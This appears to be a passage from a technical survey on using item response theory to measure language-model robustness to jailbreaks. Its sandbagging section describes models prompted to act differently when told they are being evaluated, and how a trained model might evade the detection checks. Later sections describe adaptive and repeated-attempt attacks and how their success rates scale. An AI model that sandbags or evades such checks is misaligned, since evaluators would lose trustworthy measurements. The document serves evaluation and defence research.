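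Adaptive tests are poorly suited to checking person fit. When P is exactly 0.5, passing and failing are equally probable, so the item contributes nothing to the difference between l and its expected value. An adaptive test is designed to choose such items. A tester who wants to check for odd response patterns has to add some attacks that are clearly too easy or too hard, which makes the test longer.

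### Catching models that behave better when tested

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person fit to look for sandbagging, or deliberately changing one's performance on a test. A sandbagging model usually hides an ability, but on a safety test it could also hide a willingness to comply. The researchers produced this behavior by telling a model in its system prompt that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible.

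The experiment included three versions of sandbagging. In uniform sandbagging, the model was extra cautious on every item. In targeted sandbagging, it was extra cautious only in the harm category where it was weakest, and in triggered sandbagging, only when a certain phrase appeared. Each version had three framings: a plain instruction, a persona for the model to adopt, and an incentive. The test used 196 HarmBench items. The auditor knew the items' difficulties and discriminations, but had no earlier answers from the model and didn't know which runs were sandbagged.

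The cutoff was an l_z of −0.87, and 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below it. The table shows the share of sandbagged runs below the cutoff.

| Kind of sandbagging | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person fit flagged 80% to 100% of the selective runs in each framing. These rates are rough because each cell had only about ten runs, but the gap between selective and uniform sandbagging is clear. A model that is more cautious everywhere answers as a more robust model would, so its pattern looks normal.

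Uniform sandbagging changes θ by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added a check that compares θ on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This check caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

The second check requires an accurate earlier estimate of θ. If a model has been equally cautious in every test it has taken, its earlier θ is inflated too, and nothing looks unusual. θ will also rise legitimately if a developer improves the model's safety training.

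A 10% false-positive rate is high if few models sandbag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag and the test catches 95% of them. It would flag about 47 sandbagging models and 95 honest ones, so only a third of its flags would be correct. Using both checks makes false alarms at least as common, since either one can flag a model.

An honest model can also have an odd answer pattern for reasons covered earlier. Its developer may have patched one family of hard attacks, the judge may misclassify its refusals, or the items may measure two traits. A low l_z is a good reason to look at a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

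The experiment's main limit is that the researchers prompted the models to sandbag rather than training them to do it. A prompted model follows a crude instruction without adjusting its answers to look statistically plausible. A model trained to avoid detection might spread its extra refusals evenly over the items, or imitate the pattern of a model with a higher θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show whether the checks would catch such a model.

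### Checking which model gave the answers

The same answers can help confirm that a hosting service is still serving the model it claims to. The service may switch to a cheaper compressed version or update the model without changing its name, and a θ estimated before the change then no longer applies.

Checking θ alone is often enough to detect that one model has been substituted for another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40 items per benchmark could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models on at least one of eight benchmarks. The auditor doesn't know in advance which benchmark that will be, so a full check could take up to 320 items. The models in the other 41 pairs had similar θ values on every benchmark, but still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items across all eight.

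The researchers had 16 hosted models answer 500 chosen items again. They compared the new answers with earlier ones item by item and matched each hosted model to the model whose earlier answers agreed most. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

Such a comparison needs a baseline, because a hosted model doesn't always repeat its answers. The median model disagreed with its earlier results on 2.8% of items with the Do-Not-Answer judge and on 25% with the TruthfulQA judge, where a small change in wording can change the verdict. One model disagreed with its results from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. The researchers conclude that this model had changed, because they expected only 2.0% from resampling. The evidence looks weaker because the median model's rate was already 25% under the same judge.

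A change may also affect only part of a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studied two small open models and found a change concentrated in particular kinds of behavior, which a single overall score would not have shown. Reasoning could also hide a change. Companies sometimes switch reasoning off to save money, and a model that passes a safety test when it reasons before answering may fail the same test when it doesn't. An auditor should therefore test with reasoning on and off, and keep separate reference answers for each setting.

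## What a calibrated score says about determined attackers

An item bank contains prompts written before the test, and θ predicts how often a model will resist similar prompts under fixed conditions. A determined attacker can resend a failed prompt, change it in response to the model's answer, and stop after one success. Security researchers therefore judge a defense by the strongest attack against it, while θ describes how well the model resists typical attacks.

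The gap between the two can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero, using fixed prompts or generic attack programs. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, adapted it to the defense and ran it with ample computing power. Their ASR was above 90% for most of the 12. One defense had an ASR of 2% under a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% under theirs. If a = 1, their attack on that defense was about seven units harder to resist than the benchmark's.

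Information about the defense also helped attackers. Against one of the 12 defenses, the ASR was 76% when the attacking program had no information about how the defense worked and 95% when it had full information. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a red-teaming competition (a contest to break the systems) collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so this difference partly reflects how much effort went in.

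### Attacks tuned to one model

An adaptive attack can also violate calibration's assumption that each item has one difficulty for all models. Suppose an attacker runs the same program against models A and B and gets prompts X and Y, respectively. Model A resists X 10% of the time and Y 80% of the time, and the rates are reversed for model B. If both items have positive discrimination, the two-parameter model requires the language model with the higher θ to resist both prompts more often, so no values of a, b and θ can reproduce these results.

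If the tester added X to a bank and calibrated it on 192 models, most of those models might resist it easily. X would then get a low difficulty, and an adaptive test would seldom send it to a model with a high θ, even though X is a very strong attack on A.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how well such attacks transfer. They optimized strings of characters on one open model and sent them to another, Qwen3 8B, where they succeeded on 15% of harmful goals. The success rate rose over the first few optimization steps and then leveled off, so further optimization on the first model added little to the attack's success on the second. They didn't optimize strings directly on Qwen3 8B, but when they did so on the smaller Qwen3 4B, the attack succeeded on 36% of goals.

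### Two models that each fail 1% of the time

Repeated attempts are a problem even when the attacker never changes the prompt. Suppose two models each fail 1% of single attempts. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. Model B always fails on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest.

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts that break model A | Prompts that break model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
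| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Someone who wants one particular harmful answer can almost certainly get it from A with a few hundred attempts, and will probably never get it from B. The average pass rate is 99% for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them, and θ doesn't either if all the prompts have the same item values.

This happens because a fitted pass probability of 99% can mean either that this model would fail once in a hundred attempts or that one in a hundred models with the same θ would always fail. Stanford AIMS Lab assumes the first meaning when it equates a prompt's success probability over repeated attempts with the probability from an IRT curve. But a calibration with one response per model and item, like the large study of safety benchmarks described earlier, doesn't show which meaning is right.

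Repeating each prompt a few times would separate A from B. If the tester sends each of 1,000 prompts ten times, A will fail at least once on about 96 of them, and usually only once. B will fail all ten times on ten prompts.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Real models fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied data from Best-of-N, the attack described earlier, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Averaged over prompts, however, the ASR after K attempts followed a much slower pattern for most models:

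−ln(ASR) ≈ C × K^(−s).

C and s are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is high, the left side is roughly the share of prompts on which the attacker hasn't yet succeeded. Halving that share takes four times as many attempts if s is 0.5, and 16 times as many if s is 0.25.

This happens because some prompts have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. They keep failing long after the others have succeeded, which slows the rise of the average. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the pattern appears exactly when the density of prompts with success probability p is proportional to p^(s−1) near zero. The distribution of these probabilities therefore determines how fast the ASR grows. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the pattern. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the limit, so the model had no group of nearly immune prompts, and its ASR rose faster.

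The following ASRs are calculated from the published values of C and s.

| Model | s | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 2.6% | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 3.2% | 44% | 82% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini start level and then separate, much like models A and B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet starts as the least robust of the four and ends as the second most robust. The single-attempt figures are the least reliable, because the formula is meant for large K. The attempts also weren't fully independent, because the original researchers sampled in batches and stopped at the first success.

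These curves are hard to summarize with a single θ. If the two-parameter model described repeated attempts correctly, the language model with the higher θ would resist every prompt more often and have the lower ASR after any number of attempts, so two language models' curves could never cross.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random text changes with a model trained to write adversarial text, both targeting GPT-4.1 mini. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of prompts, compared with 75% for the trained model.

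Feng and colleagues also showed that a tester can predict such results without making all the attempts. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate s from n attempts per prompt. The prediction for a larger number N is

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^s.

If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and s is 0.3, the predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. In 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, predictions from 100 attempts missed the true ASR after 1,000 by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method missed by 12.0 points, largely because it treats any prompt with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

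The prediction applies to an attacker who keeps repeating one procedure, but not to one who learns from each refusal, because that attacker's chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. A hundred attempts at each of 159 prompts also require 15,900 responses, which is a lot by the standards of adaptive testing. In one of the combinations, though, ten attempts per prompt were enough to predict the ASR after 50 very closely.

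### Robustness as a curve

A tester can report how the ASR changes with the attacker's effort instead of giving a single score. The number of attempts is the simplest measure of effort, but one attempt can take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore counted the arithmetic operations an attack requires, in trillions (TFLOPs).

The researchers tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. One attack put the request into existing templates, another had a language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the most resource-intensive one used the target's own weights to optimize a string of characters. Each attack could query the target up to ten times per goal. The researchers used 200 goals from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

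The table shows the HarmBench results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Cost is the average computation used per goal by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the goals.

| Model size (parameters) | Templates, cost in TFLOPs | Templates, final ASR | Optimized strings, cost in TFLOPs | Optimized strings, final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
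| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |

Breaking the largest model with optimized strings takes 20 times as much effort as breaking the smallest, but with templates it takes less than three times as much. An attacker would use the templates, so the largest model's extra resistance to optimized strings offers little protection in practice.

Model size, rather than robustness, could account for most of the twentyfold increase. Each optimization step runs the target model about 130 times, and a model with 14 times as many parameters needs about 14 times as much computation per run. The fall in the final ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists this attack.

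The curves also showed differences that testing at a single budget would have missed. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under the rewriting attack, the original was more robust at low cost but less robust at high cost. For the safety-trained version, the cost of achieving half of the harmful goals with templates varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

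Other researchers measure effort differently. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of harmful goals a tester has achieved against the number of strategies tried, and summarizes the plot by the area under it. Suppose testers try five strategies and achieve 60% of the goals against each of two AI agents. If every success comes with the first strategy for one agent and with the fifth for the other, the area, taken as the sum of the plot's five heights, is 3.0 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to conversations in which up to eight hostile follow-ups press a model to abandon a correct answer.

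Most of the rise in a curve may come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one iterative attack succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of its 670 successes came at the first step. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 didn't iterate. Short tests may therefore capture much of what generic attack programs can do. But a curve also flattens when the program has no new attacks to try, and a person might still have some.

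Effort curves have worked well for the attacks that researchers chose to run, but their main weakness is that they don't show how well a better attack would do with the same effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no attacks designed around a particular defense, and that such attacks would probably change the results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, measures effort in both tokens and elapsed time, neither of which includes the hours a skilled person spends thinking.

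### Attack method and effort as terms in the model

IRT itself can take the attacker into account. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, adds terms to the one-parameter model for other influences on a result. Examiners mostly use it for essays, where a severe rater lowers everybody's marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual version, with terms for the person, the task, the rater and the score category. A version for attacks could be

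ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − g − m − e,

where P is the chance that the model resists, g is the difficulty of refusing the goal, m is the strength of the attack method and e is the effect of effort.

Suppose a model with θ = 3 faces an easy goal (g = −1) and a weak method (m = −0.5). For a single attempt, e is 0, so the log-odds of resisting are 4.5 and the model resists 98.9% of the time. If attempts are independent and rarely succeed, the log-odds of resisting all K attempts are lower by about ln K. For ten attempts, they fall by 2.3 to 2.2, so the model resists all ten about 90% of the time.

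This deals with part of the calibration problem, because m describes the attacking program and not any one prompt.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a many-facet model to ratings of hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate ones to human and AI ratings of summaries. Nobody seems to have fitted a many-facet model with attack methods and budgets as terms.

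*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test. The study had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four attack methods on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 attempts at each. For each target, it fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of a successful attack to the gap in general capability between attacker and target, measured by a knowledge and reasoning benchmark. This resembles the Rasch formula, with the attacker's capability in place of the item's difficulty.

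Across targets, capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest ASR, but only after Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability predicted. A many-facet model could handle these four by estimating θ from the attack results instead of a knowledge test, but it would also require the lines for different targets to be parallel, a condition the researchers didn't impose.

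The terms in a many-facet model are added together, so a change that makes a language model more robust must raise its log-odds of resisting every attack method by the same amount. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 4B tests this prediction. The last column is calculated from the HarmBench attack success rates (ASRs).

| Attack | ASR, original | ASR, safety-trained | Change in log-odds of resisting |
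|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 98% | 75% | +2.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | +0.2 |
| Optimized strings | 36% | 67% | −1.3 |

The changes also differ in sign. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used natural-language attacks, which optimized strings don't resemble. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar result for models assigned personas. A persona's effect depended on the model and the attack, and in one setting different roles changed an ASR of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

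If a tester adds a separate term for each combination of model and attack method, the formula will fit. But the tester can't then predict how a model will do against a method it hasn't faced, so they have to try every method on every new model.

The effort term is also unreliable. Subtracting ln K is roughly right for model A in the two-model example until its failures become common, but completely wrong for model B, for which repetition produces no new failures. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a more suitable formula, which gives each prompt a barrier to success and a susceptibility to attack, and describes a model by the averages, spreads and correlation of the two. The formula fitted three families of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but only for repeated random alterations.

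### Screening before red-teaming

A tester can also use the calibrated test only for screening, and use open-ended red-teaming to look for the worst case. If a model fails against well-known attacks, there is little point in paying experts to find new ones. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests using the same item bank for broad screening and for harder tests of suspected weaknesses.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) followed a similar plan, though without IRT. After testing on two benchmarks of published attacks, a security team expanded 808 prompts into about 15,000 using eight strategies, which it grouped by attacker sophistication. In the most advanced, a language model could pursue its goal for up to 20 turns. This stage was also automated, so it might have missed attacks that people would find.

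Screening is most trustworthy when a model does badly, because a successful known attack is direct evidence of a weakness. A high θ is much weaker evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues report that defenses with attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If the same is true of models, the model with the highest θ could be the one its developers fitted most closely to old attacks.

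Researchers don't yet seem to have checked this by estimating θ for many models and then giving the same red team equal time with each. Without equal time, the results are hard to compare. Participants in the competition found 265 successful attacks on one defense and 178 on another, but they may just have spent more time on the first. Even if ten people each spend 40 hours on a model without success, the tester has learned only that it withstood 400 hours of work by those people, and someone else may break it soon after.
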